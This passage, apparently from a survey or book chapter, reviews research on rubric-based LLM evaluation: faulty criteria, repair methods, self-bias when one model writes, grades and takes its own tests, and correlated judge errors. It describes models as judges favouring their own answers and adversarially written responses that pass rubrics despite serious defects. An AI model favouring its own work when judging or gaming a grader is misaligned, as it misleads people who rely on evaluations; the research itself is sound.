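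Some bad criteria look like improvements. In *Rubrics on Trial*, Yang, Pan and colleagues (2026) had a model add a plausible but harmful criterion to standard rubrics from three benchmarks, then asked two models which version was better. Judging by the rubric text alone, DeepSeek-V4-Flash chose the original 72 percent of the time on one benchmark and about 40 percent on the other two. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite chose it 15 to 36 percent of the time. The damaged version always had an extra criterion, which the models may have mistaken for thoroughness. When the same models compared responses written to satisfy each version, they identified the better rubric 65 to 91 percent of the time.

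### Trying the rubric on good and bad responses

For this check, the researcher scores responses of known quality and looks at the verdict on each criterion. Under the original leaflet rubric, the two summaries got the same verdict on three of the four criteria, and only the worse one met the fourth, friendly tone. The check would show the researcher that the rubric ranks the worse summary higher. It wouldn't show that the missing criterion is about alcohol, but it would give the researcher a reason to look for what the rubric leaves out.

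One pair of responses is not enough to justify deleting a criterion. Friendliness may be a real strength, even if the better summary happened to lack it, and naming the drug matters even though both summaries did it. A criterion that favours the worse response across many pairs is a much stronger candidate for removal.

Shen, Qiu and colleagues (2026) automate this check in *Rethinking Rubric Generation for Improving LLM Judge and Reward Modeling*. They first give a model the task and eight sample responses and prompt it to write criteria. If more than two of the eight responses meet a criterion, the model splits it into narrower ones. The method discards new criteria that overlap with existing ones or favour a response by the small model Llama 3 8B over one by GPT-4o. It stops after 15 rejections. On average, rubrics grew from 7.4 criteria to about 20.

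They tested the rubrics on 350 pairs of responses from JudgeBench, which covers knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and coding, and on PPE, a set of 10,200 human preferences between chatbot responses. The table shows the percentage of pairs each judge got right.

| Rubric | GPT-4o, JudgeBench | GPT-4o, PPE | Llama 3.1 405B, JudgeBench | Llama 3.1 405B, PPE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 55.6 | 67.1 | 57.4 | 66.9 |
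| Written from the task alone | 42.9 | 55.2 | 41.5 | 56.7 |
| Written with sample responses | 66.8 | 64.7 | 56.0 | 65.9 |
| Repaired, equal weights | 70.0 | 71.2 | 61.1 | 68.2 |
| Repaired, weights adjusted for overlap | 73.3 | 73.7 | 64.8 | 70.9 |

Both judges did worse with rubrics written from the task alone than with no rubric. For GPT-4o on JudgeBench, most of the improvement over those rubrics came from showing the rubric writer sample responses, rather than from repairs. In the other three columns, rubrics written with samples were still slightly worse than no rubric, but became better than no rubric after repairs.

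The 42.9 percent figure may exaggerate how misleading the first rubrics were. In this method, a response wins only if it scores higher than the other, so ties may have counted as errors. Generic criteria that both responses meet produce many ties.

The choice of sample responses mattered more than the repairs. Repaired rubrics did best, at 73.3 percent, with samples from GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro. They reached only 62.3 percent with samples from GPT-4o alone and 60.3 percent with samples from GPT-4o and a small Llama model, both lower than the 66.8 percent that unrepaired rubrics reached with the GPT-4o and Gemini samples. Small differences between versions are weak evidence that one is better, because the version with equal weights ranged from 66.3 to 70.0 percent when Shen and colleagues changed only the number of rejections before stopping.

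Using a weaker model to detect bad criteria is convenient because nobody has to label the responses, but the weaker model sometimes meets a valid criterion that the stronger one misses. If Llama's summary includes the alcohol warning and GPT-4o's omits it, the filter will discard the criterion requiring that warning, which is the most important one to keep.

The last row of the table adjusts for criteria that tend to pass and fail together. Shen and colleagues derive an upper limit on the chance that a rubric picks the wrong response. Suppose there are m criteria with equal weights, each favours the better response by an average amount μ with variance σ², and any two have correlation ρ. The limit then simplifies to

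exp(−½ · (μ²/σ²) · m / (1 + (m − 1)ρ))

The last fraction is the same one that gave the effective number of judges on a panel. Ten criteria with a correlation of 0.5 are equivalent to only 1.8 independent ones, so adding near-copies hardly lowers the limit. The adjusted weights reduce the combined influence of groups of correlated criteria. Calculating them requires no labelled responses, because they depend only on how the criteria's verdicts vary together.

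### Difficulty and discrimination

With responses from many systems, a researcher can measure how much each criterion contributes to telling them apart. The item response theory that Land and Bikel used to find wrong answer keys works here too, with the systems as the students and the criteria as the exam questions. Without the floor and ceiling, the chance that a system with ability θ meets a criterion is

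P = σ(a(θ − b)), where σ(u) = 1 / (1 + e^(−u))

Here the difficulty b is the ability at which a system has a 50 percent chance of meeting the criterion. The discrimination a is again how sharply the criterion separates strong systems from weak ones. A criterion's information, a²P(1 − P), measures how much its verdict helps to estimate a system's ability θ, where P is the probability that the system meets the criterion.

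Here are three invented leaflet criteria, with a weak system at θ = −1 and a strong one at θ = 1:

| Criterion | b | a | Weak system passes | Strong system passes | Information at θ = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Includes the alcohol warning | 0 | 2 | 12% | 88% | 1.00 |
| Has a friendly tone | 0 | 0.5 | 38% | 62% | 0.06 |
| Names the drug | −3 | 2 | 98% | Over 99% | 0.01 |

The standard error of an ability estimate is 1 divided by the square root of the total information. Four criteria like the first would therefore give a standard error of 0.5 at θ = 0, while 64 criteria like the second would be needed for the same standard error.

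A criterion that every current system meets can still be important, even though it doesn't help rank them. If a researcher deletes the requirement to name the drug for that reason, the rubric will miss a later system's failure to name it. It makes sense to keep such criteria, especially for safety requirements, and to leave them out only when the aim is to rank systems with less grading.

The ability estimate also comes from the same criteria. If most of them reward length, long-winded systems will be rated as strong, and a sound criterion about brevity will look faulty. Statistical screening can find a criterion that conflicts with the rest of the rubric, but it can't determine whether the criterion or the rest of the rubric is right.

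Chen, Sun and colleagues (2026) build a complete screening method on this theory in *CalibratedRubric*. It starts by removing criteria on which judges disagree. An earlier method kept a criterion only if every judge agreed on every system's response. Suppose three judges each make independent errors 4.5 percent of the time and there are ten systems. The chance that a criterion survives is then

(0.955³ + 0.045³)¹⁰ ≈ 0.25

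Three quarters of the criteria would be removed, regardless of how useful they are. CalibratedRubric instead computes (agreements + 1) / (responses + 2) for each criterion and, at its strictest setting, keeps those that score at least 0.80. With ten responses, a criterion on which the judges agree nine times scores 10/12, or 0.83, and is kept, while one with eight agreements scores 0.75 and is removed.

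On the legal tasks of JudgmentBench, this filter raised the judges' agreement with human labels from 0.604 to 0.743, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Some of that rise is unsurprising, because removing the criteria that judges find hard leaves easier ones. In a test on financial decisions, the filter kept only 286 of 624 criteria. It needs at least three judges, and it can't detect a criterion that they all misread in the same way.

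The method then picks criteria one at a time, always choosing the one that adds most to the information already collected. For the financial decisions, it needed 49 criteria to reach a correlation of 0.95 with the ranking from a separate half of the criteria, while random selection needed 131. Both halves came from the same pool, however, so a requirement missing from that pool would not affect the result.

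The experiments give less support to the estimates of discrimination. A simpler model, in which all criteria share the same discrimination, did better in statistical comparisons on five of the six datasets. Most of the datasets covered only 6 or 15 systems, which is too few to estimate a separate value for each criterion well. The fitted model also assumes that discrimination is positive. If stronger systems tend to fail a criterion, the model can give that criterion a low value but can't show that it is negatively related to performance. A plain correlation between the criterion and the rest of the score would show this.

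A criterion may also separate systems poorly because the judge applies it badly. *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory* (2026) uses the same theory to examine the judge, treating rewordings of its prompt as the exam questions and the quality of each response as the student's ability. *From Structure to Validity* considers both problems when it splits a broad criterion into narrower ones. It compares possible splits by how well they separate responses, how much they overlap, and whether judges give the same scores and find the same differences between responses.

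### Repairing a rubric with responses written to test it

A rubric's faults can take a long time to show up in real responses. *Rubric Armor*, by Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), describes a system called RubricArmor that writes bad responses on purpose to expose them. In each round, a model tries to write a response that meets every criterion but has a serious defect. A second model confirms that the response passes, and a third confirms that the defect is real and matters. The system then revises the rubric and accepts the revision only if the bad response loses points and a reviewing model finds that the other valid criteria are intact.

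If a rubric for a question about the capital of France checks only for "Paris", a response that places Paris in Asia can pass. In the leaflet case, the attacking model might write a short, friendly summary that names the drug and its side effects but omits the alcohol warning, though it would have to know that the omission matters.

*Rubrics on Trial* addresses the opposite fault, criteria that a good response doesn't need. It starts with an empty rubric and puts each proposed criterion through two comparisons:

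1. A model writes a response that meets the criterion, then edits it as little as possible so that it fails.
2. A model writes the best response it can that fails the criterion, then edits it as little as possible so that it passes.

The criterion enters the rubric only if the version that meets it is better in both comparisons. In one example, the question is which of 21, 27 and 29 is prime, and the proposed criterion requires at least two separate reasoning steps. In the first comparison, removing the steps leaves a bare answer, so the criterion looks useful. In the second, the model writes that 29 is the only option not divisible by 3. Adding a step doesn't improve this already good answer, so the system rejects the criterion.

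Both papers measured how often rubrics gave the better of two responses a higher score. They gave half credit for ties and averaged the results over the same nine test sets. RubricArmor reached 77.1 percent, against 70.1 for rubrics written directly from the task. Rubrics on Trial reached 79.2, against 71.1. The equal-weight version of Shen and colleagues' method scored only 2.0 and 0.5 points above these baseline rubrics in the two comparisons, so its advantage may not carry over to newer models.

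Tests that removed parts of each method suggest that writing actual responses is worthwhile. When RubricArmor only described possible defects without writing a response that had them, accuracy fell to 71.7 percent. When Rubrics on Trial compared the texts of rubrics instead of responses, its accuracy fell to 74.3 percent, and when it used only the first of its two comparisons, its accuracy was 76.1 percent. RubricArmor also improved its rubrics without making them much longer. With one writer model, the average rubric on JudgeBench went from 4.36 to 4.66 criteria.

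The two headline figures come from different rubric writers, so they don't show which method is better. Both teams also reported JudgeBench results with three of the same writers, and both used GPT-4.1 mini to apply the rubrics:

| Rubric writer | Plain rubric | Rubrics on Trial | Plain rubric, RubricArmor's test | RubricArmor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.1 | 78.7 | 86.2 | 85.4 | 86.3 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 71.2 | 81.5 | 67.7 | 76.1 |
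| GPT-4.1 | 60.9 | 64.0 | 61.5 | 64.8 |

With GLM-5.1, Rubrics on Trial gained 7.5 points and RubricArmor gained 0.9, yet they finished level. Rubrics on Trial started with plain rubrics that scored lower, so a better initial prompt might provide much of the gain that a repair method appears to add.

Both systems need many model calls for each rubric, and both depend on a model to recognise the better response. *Rubrics on Trial* gives complex code as a case where that model may be wrong. Its mistake then becomes part of the rubric, and a cheaper judge repeats it on every response. A rubric edit that preserves a judge's accuracy on a benchmark can also shift its verdicts in another domain.

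### When people should see the responses

People reviewing a rubric often don't know what they want until they have seen some responses. Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues (2024) documented this in *Who Validates the Validators?* using a tool called EvalGen. GPT-4 suggests criteria, which the user can edit, and writes several automatic checks for each criterion. The user marks a sample of responses as good or bad, and EvalGen keeps the checks that agree best with those marks.

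Nine people who build products with language models used EvalGen on a system that picks out well-known people and organisations in tweets. Most liked the suggested criteria, but while grading, they redefined them, added new ones and went back to change earlier grades. Shankar and colleagues call this *criteria drift*. One participant who graded first found rules that weren't in the original instructions. Another, who had started with the criteria, said everyone should have to look at 20 examples first. The study is small and the models are old, but the drift was in the people's judgments, so better models won't necessarily remove it.

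The researchers also compared EvalGen with a fully automatic system on two tasks, choosing EvalGen's criteria themselves. For product descriptions, EvalGen caught 73 percent of the bad responses with four checks, while the automatic system caught 49 percent with nine. Both wrongly rejected 39 percent of the good responses. For medical records, each caught only a third of the bad responses.

These findings conflict with the rule Zhang and colleagues followed for RubricBench, where annotators wrote criteria from the request alone. That rule keeps annotators from writing criteria to justify a response they already prefer, but nobody can foresee every way a response might go wrong. Shen and colleagues' results support looking at responses, since sample responses raised GPT-4o's accuracy on JudgeBench by 24 points.

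Those samples were separate from the responses under test, which suggests a way to satisfy both sides. A researcher can draft criteria from the task, try them on responses from systems outside the comparison, revise them, and then fix the rubric before scoring. The trial responses should come from the same domain as the test and include some from strong systems, because responses from weak systems may all lack the same thing. If a test response still exposes a fault in the rubric, the researcher can correct it and rescore every system.

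A reviewer can also be swayed by a model's rubric. *Frontier AI performance across the business disciplines* (2026) controls for this by revealing material in stages. Annotators first check the question and the expert's solution, then write their own rubric before seeing the response. They grade the response with that rubric, and only afterwards see the automatic rubric and scores, which they compare with their own. This takes much longer than approving a finished rubric, so it suits a sample of rubrics better than thousands of them.

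## What happens when one model fills several roles

Suppose a model, A, takes the medicine leaflet test and also helps to run it. If A wrote the test, it may have chosen leaflets it understands well or put its own misreading into an answer key. Either would help A even if a computer program did the marking. If A wrote the rubric, the criteria may reward its habits, such as a friendly tone, and omit what it tends to forget, such as the alcohol warning. A different judge could apply those criteria perfectly and still favour A. If A is the judge, it may pass its own summary because it again fails to notice the missing warning, even if people wrote the leaflets and the rubric. Replacing A in one of these roles does not remove any advantage it gets from the others.

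### Measuring self-bias with ranks

Xu, Agrawal and colleagues (2025), in *When LLMs Benchmark Themselves*, a study from Google and ETH Zurich, measure *self-bias* by comparing a model's rank in its own evaluation with its rank in other models' evaluations. Let rᵢⱼ be model i's average rank when model j runs the evaluation, where 1 is best. With n models,

biasᵢ = rᵢᵢ − (sum of rᵢⱼ over the other models j) / (n − 1)

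A negative self-bias means that the model favours itself. For example, if a model's average rank is 1.4 in its own evaluation and 1.9 and 2.1 in two others, the mean of the other two is 2.0, so its self-bias is 1.4 − 2.0 = −0.6.

The other models may be biased too, which can exaggerate the result. Suppose three equally good models would each have an average rank of 2 under a fair evaluator. If each model improves its own average rank by 0.4, to 1.6, when it is the evaluator, the other two fall to 2.2. The formula then gives 1.6 − 2.2 = −0.6, although each model favored itself by only 0.4. With n equally biased models, the formula exaggerates the bias by a factor of n/(n − 1), so the effect is largest when few models are compared. Xu and colleagues therefore describe their measure as relative, not based on an absolute standard of quality.

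### Three models as translators, test writers and judges

The study tested Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4.1 and Claude Opus 4 on translating into English from Bemba, Kurdish, Aymara and Luo. These languages have much less text to learn from than English, so the models' translations differ noticeably in quality. For each language, a model wrote 200 texts and all three translated them. The model that wrote the texts then scored the translations from 1 to 6. The table shows the average ranks across the four languages.

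| Translator | Gemini runs the test | GPT-4.1 runs the test | Claude runs the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1.222 | 1.509 | 1.457 |
| GPT-4.1 | 1.525 | 1.222 | 1.506 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 1.564 | 1.782 | 1.123 |

Every model came first in its own evaluation. A researcher who relied only on Claude's evaluation would have picked Claude as the translator, even though it came last in the other two.

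The same table allows a fairer comparison, which compares each pair of models using only the third model's evaluation. Gemini beats GPT-4.1 in Claude's evaluation and beats Claude in GPT-4.1's, while GPT-4.1 beats Claude in Gemini's. These results give a consistent order of Gemini, GPT-4.1, then Claude, although two of the three gaps are only about 0.05 or less.

To separate the roles, Xu and colleagues also had the models write texts without scoring the translations, which they left to an independent program, MetricX-QE. In another condition, the models scored translations of 200 human-written texts per language. These are the average self-biases:

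| Role | Gemini 2.5 Pro | GPT-4.1 | Claude Opus 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test writing | −0.124 | −0.239 | −0.093 |
| Judging | −0.302 | −0.443 | −0.303 |
| Both | −0.261 | −0.294 | −0.550 |

Xu and colleagues conclude that the two biases compound, because all three models were significantly more biased when they did both jobs than when they only wrote the test. But that comparison adds judging to test writing, so it shows only that judging adds bias. Finding out whether test writing adds bias to judging would require keeping the judge and changing who wrote the texts. The closest comparison is between the last two rows, where Gemini and GPT-4.1 were less biased when they did both jobs than when they only judged. Only Claude's results fit the claim. The two rows use different texts, and Xu and colleagues warn that they are not directly comparable, so compounding remains plausible but unproven.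 A better test would have every model judge translations of its own texts and of the other models' texts.

The size of the bias also depends on the task. In the opposite direction, from English into Bemba and Aymara, no model's self-bias was larger than 0.15. From Chinese into English, nearly all the scores were close to perfect, which left little room for favouritism. The three models ranked three weaker open models in the same order on Bemba, so a model that judges its close rivals poorly can still be useful for ranking others.

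### Why a model's own texts suit it

In the main experiment, the models wrote each text together with a reference translation. A model that has to supply the answer may avoid questions it can't answer, which makes the test easier. When Gemini wrote Bemba texts without reference translations, the translations averaged 8.49 on MetricX-QE, where lower is better, compared with 2.73 when it also wrote the references. The other two models' texts became only slightly easier.

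An easier test favours the model that wrote it only if it is easier for that model than for other models. Asking for the text alone did not remove the bias. On Bemba, Gemini's self-bias shrank from −0.591 to −0.515, but GPT-4.1's grew from −0.202 to −0.253 and Claude's from −0.617 to −0.763.

Xu and colleagues think that much of the remaining bias comes from repetitive writing. In Bemba and Aymara, each model's texts resembled one another more than they resembled the other models' texts, even when the topics differed. About 22 percent of Gemini's texts got stuck repeating a phrase. Gemini kept the repetition when translating 77 of these 89 texts, compared with 81 for GPT-4.1 and 84 for Claude. This suggests that a model is slightly less likely to keep the repetition when it translates its own texts, but the difference is only four to seven texts.

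They then compared the 50 texts that were most like a model's other texts with the 50 that were least like them. Using the more varied texts reduced Gemini's self-bias from −0.400 to −0.250 and Claude's from −0.685 to −0.600, but GPT-4.1's hardly changed. The models also judged the translations, and more varied texts may do little to reduce a judge's preference for its own work.

### Answer keys that repeat the writer's mistakes

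For questions with a right answer, most of a model's advantage on its own test seems to come from wrong answer keys. In *SILENCER*, Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025) had seven models write tests with BenchMaker, the question-writing system described earlier, and take one another's tests. To measure a model's self-bias, they divide its accuracy on its own test by the average accuracy of a set of reference models, then subtract the same ratio for a human-written test. If a model scores 66 percent on its own test, where the average is 60, and 50 percent on the human-written test, where the average is also 50, its self-bias is 66/60 − 50/50 = 0.1. A positive number here means favouritism, the opposite of Xu and colleagues' convention.

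They estimated the sources of this bias by changing one part of a test at a time:

- For language style, the model reworded human-written questions, and the human answer keys stayed the same.
- For question domain, the model's own questions stayed, but OpenAI's o3-mini reworded them and supplied the answers, standing in for a person.
- For wrong labels (wrong answer keys), the human-written questions stayed, and the model's answers became the key.

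| | Mathematics | Language understanding |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong labels | 0.092 | 0.055 |
| Question domain | 0.025 | 0.008 |
| Language style | 0.021 | 0.006 |
| Total self-bias, measured separately | 0.103 | 0.058 |

Yuan and colleagues attribute 67 percent of the self-bias in mathematics and 80 percent in language understanding to wrong labels, which reward a model for repeating its own mistakes. These percentages are rough because they are shares of the sum of three estimates, which exceeds the measured total, but the order of importance is much clearer.

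*SemVerBench* (Chen and Liu, 2026) found little evidence that models score better on test items they wrote themselves when the answers are determined independently. Each item asks whether a version of a software package satisfies a stated requirement. Claude, GPT and Gemini models each proposed 60 of the 240 items, and the rest came from official test suites. The researchers discarded the models' suggested answers and kept an item only if two independent programs agreed on the answer. No model did significantly better on its own items, and Gemini did significantly worse. GPT-4.1 scored 10 points higher on its own items, but there were too few to tell whether this was chance or a real advantage. The researchers had also told the models to make the items difficult, which may have offset some of the benefit of writing them.

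SILENCER reduces self-bias by combining several writers:

1. Each writer sees the topics and other attributes that all the writers proposed, and merges the best into its own list.
2. A randomly chosen writer rewords each question.
3. The original writer sees the other models' answers and reasoning, then reconsiders its key.
4. The system pools the tests, taking more questions from writers whose tests give results similar to the pool's. It recalculates these weights until they settle.

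Average self-bias fell from 0.113 to about 0.01 across three subjects and two ways of generating questions. The correlation between models' scores on the generated and human-written tests rose from 0.655 to 0.833. The method used about 30 percent more tokens.

Most of the reduction came from pooling. In mathematics, the first three steps lowered self-bias from 0.121 to 0.100, pooling with equal weights lowered it to 0.022, and adjusting the weights lowered it to 0.014. Pooling works largely by diluting each writer's bias. If three writers each contribute a third of the questions, a bias of 0.100 should fall to about 0.033, and Yuan and colleagues measured 0.031. Each writer still has a small advantage over a target that wrote no questions. The weights also depend on agreement, so they could penalise a writer that is right when the others make the same mistake.

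### Judges that apply someone else's rubric

Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, tested whether judges favour themselves when they have no part in writing the criteria. Twelve models served both as judges and as the models being evaluated. The researchers measured how often a judge marked a criterion as met when the response had failed it. They then divided the judge's rate for its own responses by its rate for responses from unrelated models, so a ratio of 1 means no self-preference. A judge that wrongly passes 12 percent of its own failures and 8 percent of those by unrelated models has a ratio of 1.5.

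On IFEval, where a program can check instructions such as "no commas", eleven of the twelve judges had a ratio above 1, but the result was statistically significant for only two. On LiveCodeBench, where each criterion is whether code passes a particular test, the differences were much larger, with ratios of 1.8 for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 20 for GPT-5. GPT-5 was also the most accurate judge, with 97 percent of its verdicts correct, so its high ratio describes a small share of its verdicts.

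The word "preference" may be misleading here. A model that misunderstood a problem when it wrote the code is likely to misunderstand it again when it checks the code. GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, had a ratio of 6.0 for its own failures and 9.0 for GPT-5's, which looks more like a shared misunderstanding than a bias toward its own work. However, the nine open models averaged a ratio of 1.88 for code they identified as their own and 0.72 for their own code that they didn't recognise. Recognition may contribute to the bias, or the code most typical of a model may also contain its most typical mistakes.

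No program can check HealthBench's criteria, so Pombal and colleagues used the majority verdict of five judges as the standard. Six of the twelve models had ratios clearly above 1, and four had ratios clearly below 1. After adjustment for each judge's overall strictness, GPT-5 gave itself 4.6 extra points out of 100 and Gemma 3 4B gave itself 10.9. A few points can change the order of leading models. But the majority can be wrong about medicine, so GPT-5 may be right in some of its disagreements with the panel.

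Rubrics still produced much less self-preference on IFEval than asking a judge to pick the better of two responses. They had no clear advantage over asking for a single score.

### When a model's own answer may be better

A judge that ranks its own answers first may be right. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026) show why a judge's preference for its own work is hard to interpret without knowing how other judges rank the same answers. They had eight recent models answer 620 questions from practising physicians and then rank all the answers without being told which model wrote each one. Claude Opus 5 put its own answer above 99.4 percent of its competitors' answers, and the other judges also ranked it highly, at about second on average. Qwen3.8-27B put its own answer above only 18.8 percent of competitors' answers, but even that may be generous, since the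 panel ranked its answers last overall.

Ansari and colleagues therefore compare the ranks that different judges give the same answer. GPT-5.6 Sol ranked its own answers at about 1.7 on average, while the other seven judges ranked them at about 4.7, a difference of 2.94 places after correction for presentation order. All eight judges favoured their own answers, by 1.22 places on average, and even Qwen3.8-27B favoured its own by 0.32. Opus 5's difference was 0.97, which could hardly have been larger because a model that others rank about second can move up only one place.

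The average was similar, at 1.26 places, when the judges had no rubric on 100 of the questions. On another subset, revealing the authors' names lowered the average slightly, from 1.24 to 1.15, so the bias doesn't depend on the judges seeing those names.

Comparing ranks for the same answer shows that a judge ranks its own answer higher than other judges do, but not which ranking is right. GPT-5.6 Sol's ranking might reflect a strength that the other rankings miss, and the physicians' review that could help to settle this was unfinished when Ansari and colleagues published.

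Raw scores can hide a judge's preference for its own answers, because a strict judge can mark those answers down but mark other models' answers down more. GPT-5.6 Terra scored its own answers 0.75 points lower on a five-point scale than the other judges did, yet ranked them above 93.7 percent of the competition.

A judge may also seem to prefer its own answers because it can't tell good answers from bad ones on questions it finds hard. In *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026) test this with a control, replacing the judge's own wrong answer with another model's wrong answer to the same question. For example, if the judge chooses its own wrong answer over a better one 40 percent of the time, and the other model's wrong answer 36 percent of the time, only the 4-point difference is evidence of self-preference.

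They applied this control to 37,448 comparisons from four earlier studies. On average, it accounted for 89.6 percent of the apparent self-preference, and about half of the results lost statistical significance. This is a strong objection to studies without such a control, but the results varied widely between models and tasks. On MMLU, a test of general knowledge, Llama 3.3 70B still favoured its own wrong answers by 23 points. GPT-4 favoured its own inferior news summaries 18 to 23 points less than other models' inferior summaries. The control removed 99 percent of the effect in mathematics but only 68 percent on questions about truthfulness. Most of the models are old, and the judges compared pairs instead of applying rubrics.

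### Dividing up the roles

The simplest precaution is to use a writer and a judge from developers whose models are not being tested. A smaller model from the target's developer is a poor substitute. Ansari and colleagues found that judges ranked the two answers from their own model family an average of 1.27 places higher than outside judges did, although this average includes each judge's own answer. Using outside models reduces the problem but doesn't remove it, because even unrelated models share some mistakes. The precaution matters most in systems such as Bloom, where one model can run every stage.

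If every strong model is also being evaluated, a researcher can leave out each model's verdicts on itself and its relatives, or use a panel of judges. When Pombal and colleagues took the majority verdict of five judges from different families, the ratio for GPT-5's code fell from 20.2 to 4.2. On IFEval, the reductions were too small to distinguish from chance. Their regression doesn't support their conclusion that the accuracy of the judges matters more than the number of families. It predicts the average of the judges' individual ratios instead of the panel's ratio, and more accurate judges had higher ratios.

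Human-written items prevent a model from gaining through its own questions, but a model acting as judge can still favour its own answers. In the translation experiment, all three judges favoured their own translations of human-written texts. Published items can also give an advantage to models that trained on them. Yuan and colleagues found signs of this for two of their seven models in mathematics and four in language understanding.

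A model can also write questions without controlling their content. *SOMA* (2026), a test of how well models understand people's movements in video, uses Gemini 2.5 Flash to write questions and also tests it on them. Gemini fills in fixed templates, and the right and wrong options come from existing annotations of the videos, following set rules. The researchers also drop questions that Gemini and at least one other model can answer without watching the video. This design reduces the influence of Gemini's style and mistakes, but it requires already annotated material.

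Giving the judge a trustworthy answer may also help. Lin (2026), in *Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence*, had GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Sonnet 5 answer 24 open exam questions and grade both sets of answers. GPT-5.6 Sol had extracted the rubrics from published exam material, which included official answers for 16 of the questions. Lin found no evidence that judges favoured answers from their own model family. On a subset of the questions, removing the detailed criteria made no measurable difference as long as the judge had the official answer. Removing the answer too raised the scores and lowered agreement between judges from 0.888 to 0.628, on a scale where 1 means the judges are interchangeable. With only 24 questions and two model families, the study could easily have missed a small preference.

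None of these experiments isolates the advantage a model gets from writing the rubric it is scored with. To measure it, targets A and B could each write rubrics for the same tasks, and an unrelated judge could score both targets with both sets. Suppose A scores 80 and B scores 70 with A's rubrics, while A scores 74 and B scores 76 with B's. Switching from A's rubrics to B's then changes A's lead by 12 points, from 10 to −2. Averaging the two sets of scores leaves A ahead by 4. The experiment would need many tasks, because any two rubrics for one task could change the lead this much by chance.

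## How errors and framing pass from stage to stage

Suppose, for illustration, that 10 percent of a test's items, 15 percent of its rubrics and 10 percent of its judge's verdicts are faulty. If the faults are independent, the chance that a score avoids all three is 0.90 × 0.85 × 0.90, or about 0.69. At least one fault therefore affects about 31 percent of the scores, although no stage is wrong more than 15 percent of the time.

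Faults at different stages are often not independent. A confusing leaflet can lead one instance to write a bad question and another to write a bad rubric, and a vague rubric makes the judge's errors more likely. Instances with the same weights can also repeat one misunderstanding at every stage. In this example, faults affect as few as 15 percent of scores when they fall on the same cases, and 35 percent when no two coincide. The lower figure is not necessarily better, because overlapping faults are harder to notice, as when a judge shares the rubric writer's mistake and so doesn't flag it.

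A score can still be right when a fault occurs in producing it. The missing alcohol criterion does no harm when every summary includes the warning. Two faults can also cancel out, as when a rubric wrongly requires bullet points and the judge overlooks the requirement. If every fault reversed a pass-or-fail score, two faults would restore the right score, and about 28 percent of the scores would be wrong. In practice, the share would be lower because many faults don't change the score.

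The effect of an error also depends on how often the chain reuses the text that contains it. A judge's mistake affects one verdict, but a fault in a rubric can affect every response scored with it. If a model writes one rubric for the whole test, a 15 percent fault rate means a 15 percent chance that a fault affects every score.

### Why more rollouts don't fix an upstream fault

Suppose a researcher generates k sets of scenarios and rubrics and runs m rollouts on each. Let B be the variance between sets, meaning how much the true rate for one set differs from another's, and W the variance between rollouts within a set. The standard error of the average, which measures its typical distance from the average over all the sets the writer could have produced, is

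SE = √(B/k + W/(km))

Another illustration uses B = 0.0025 and W = 0.16. With this B, sets typically differ from their average by 5 percentage points. This W is the variance of a yes-or-no result that comes up 20 percent of the time (0.2 × 0.8).

| Design | Standard error | Standard error if the researcher ignores B |
|---|---|---|
| One set, 100 rollouts | 0.064 | 0.040 |
| One set, 300 rollouts | 0.055 | 0.023 |
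| Three sets, 100 rollouts each | 0.037 | 0.023 |

Tripling the rollouts on one set barely reduces the standard error, which stays above 0.05 however many rollouts are run. Spreading the same 300 rollouts over three sets reduces it much more. The last column shows the effect of ignoring B. With one set, the usual 95 percent confidence interval would contain the true average about 78 percent of the time with 100 rollouts but only 59 percent of the time with 300, because the extra rollouts narrow the interval while barely improving the estimate.

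Generating more sets of instructions doesn't remove a bias that all the sets share. If the model writing them always invents nervous novelists, and this adds 8 points to the flattery rate, the average of fifty sets will still be about 8 points too high.

A researcher can estimate B by regenerating the material a few times. Suppose three sets of 100 rollouts give rates of 14, 20 and 26 percent. The variance of these rates is 0.0036. Chance differences between rollouts account for about 0.0016 of that, leaving 0.0020 for B. An estimate from three sets is very rough, but it is better than assuming B is zero.

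*Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026) applied the same reasoning to the choice of judge and the wording of its prompt. In tests of safety and political ideology, the usual standard errors were 53 to 70 percent smaller than the corrected ones. In the safety test, which had 141 responses and three judges, the choice of judge accounted for 43.8 percent of the variance in the average score. Using three judges and three prompts instead of one of each lowered the standard error by 49 percent at nine times the cost. A design with many more repeats, at 120 times the cost, lowered it by only another 5 percent.

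The largest source of variation differs between tests. On MMLU, where a fixed answer key replaces the judge, the largest source was the questions. Messing therefore recommends running a small pilot that varies each part of the pipeline, then spending on whichever part varies most. However, Messing's rewordings all keep the same rubric. In a chain that writes its own rubrics, the pilot should also regenerate the rubrics to measure how much variation they add.

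### Judges that are wrong in the same places

A jury of several judges would correct many of their mistakes if those mistakes were unrelated. Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) had good reason to expect unrelated mistakes in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, which compared three language-model judges (GPT-5.6 Luna, Gemini 3.8 Flash and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash) with Jev, a model that writes no text and only returns a probability for each permitted answer. The judges applied the same criteria to samples from seven benchmarks with human labels.

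From each of seven samples, most of whose criteria had ordered levels, the researchers took the 12 errors about which Jev was most confident, 84 in all. Of the three language models' 252 verdicts on these cases, 242 (96 percent) repeated Jev's wrong answer.

Some of this agreement would occur even if the judges shared nothing but strictness. In one sample of chatbot replies, all 12 errors were replies called "dull" that people had found at least somewhat interesting. The language models agreed with Jev in 35 of 36 verdicts, but they often call such replies dull. To estimate how many repeats independent errors would produce, the researchers calculated, for each verdict, how often that judge gave the same wrong answer in other cases with the same criterion and human label. If Luna calls 40 percent of the other "somewhat interesting" replies dull, that verdict adds 0.4 to the expected number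 of repeats. The total is 19 expected repeats for this sample and 126.7 for all seven. The judges repeated nearly twice as many errors, so besides being strict in general, they agreed about which particular replies to mark down.

Confident errors are an extreme subset. Across all of Jev's errors, the share of repeats was 19 to 34 percentage points above the baseline in six samples and 9 points above it in the seventh.

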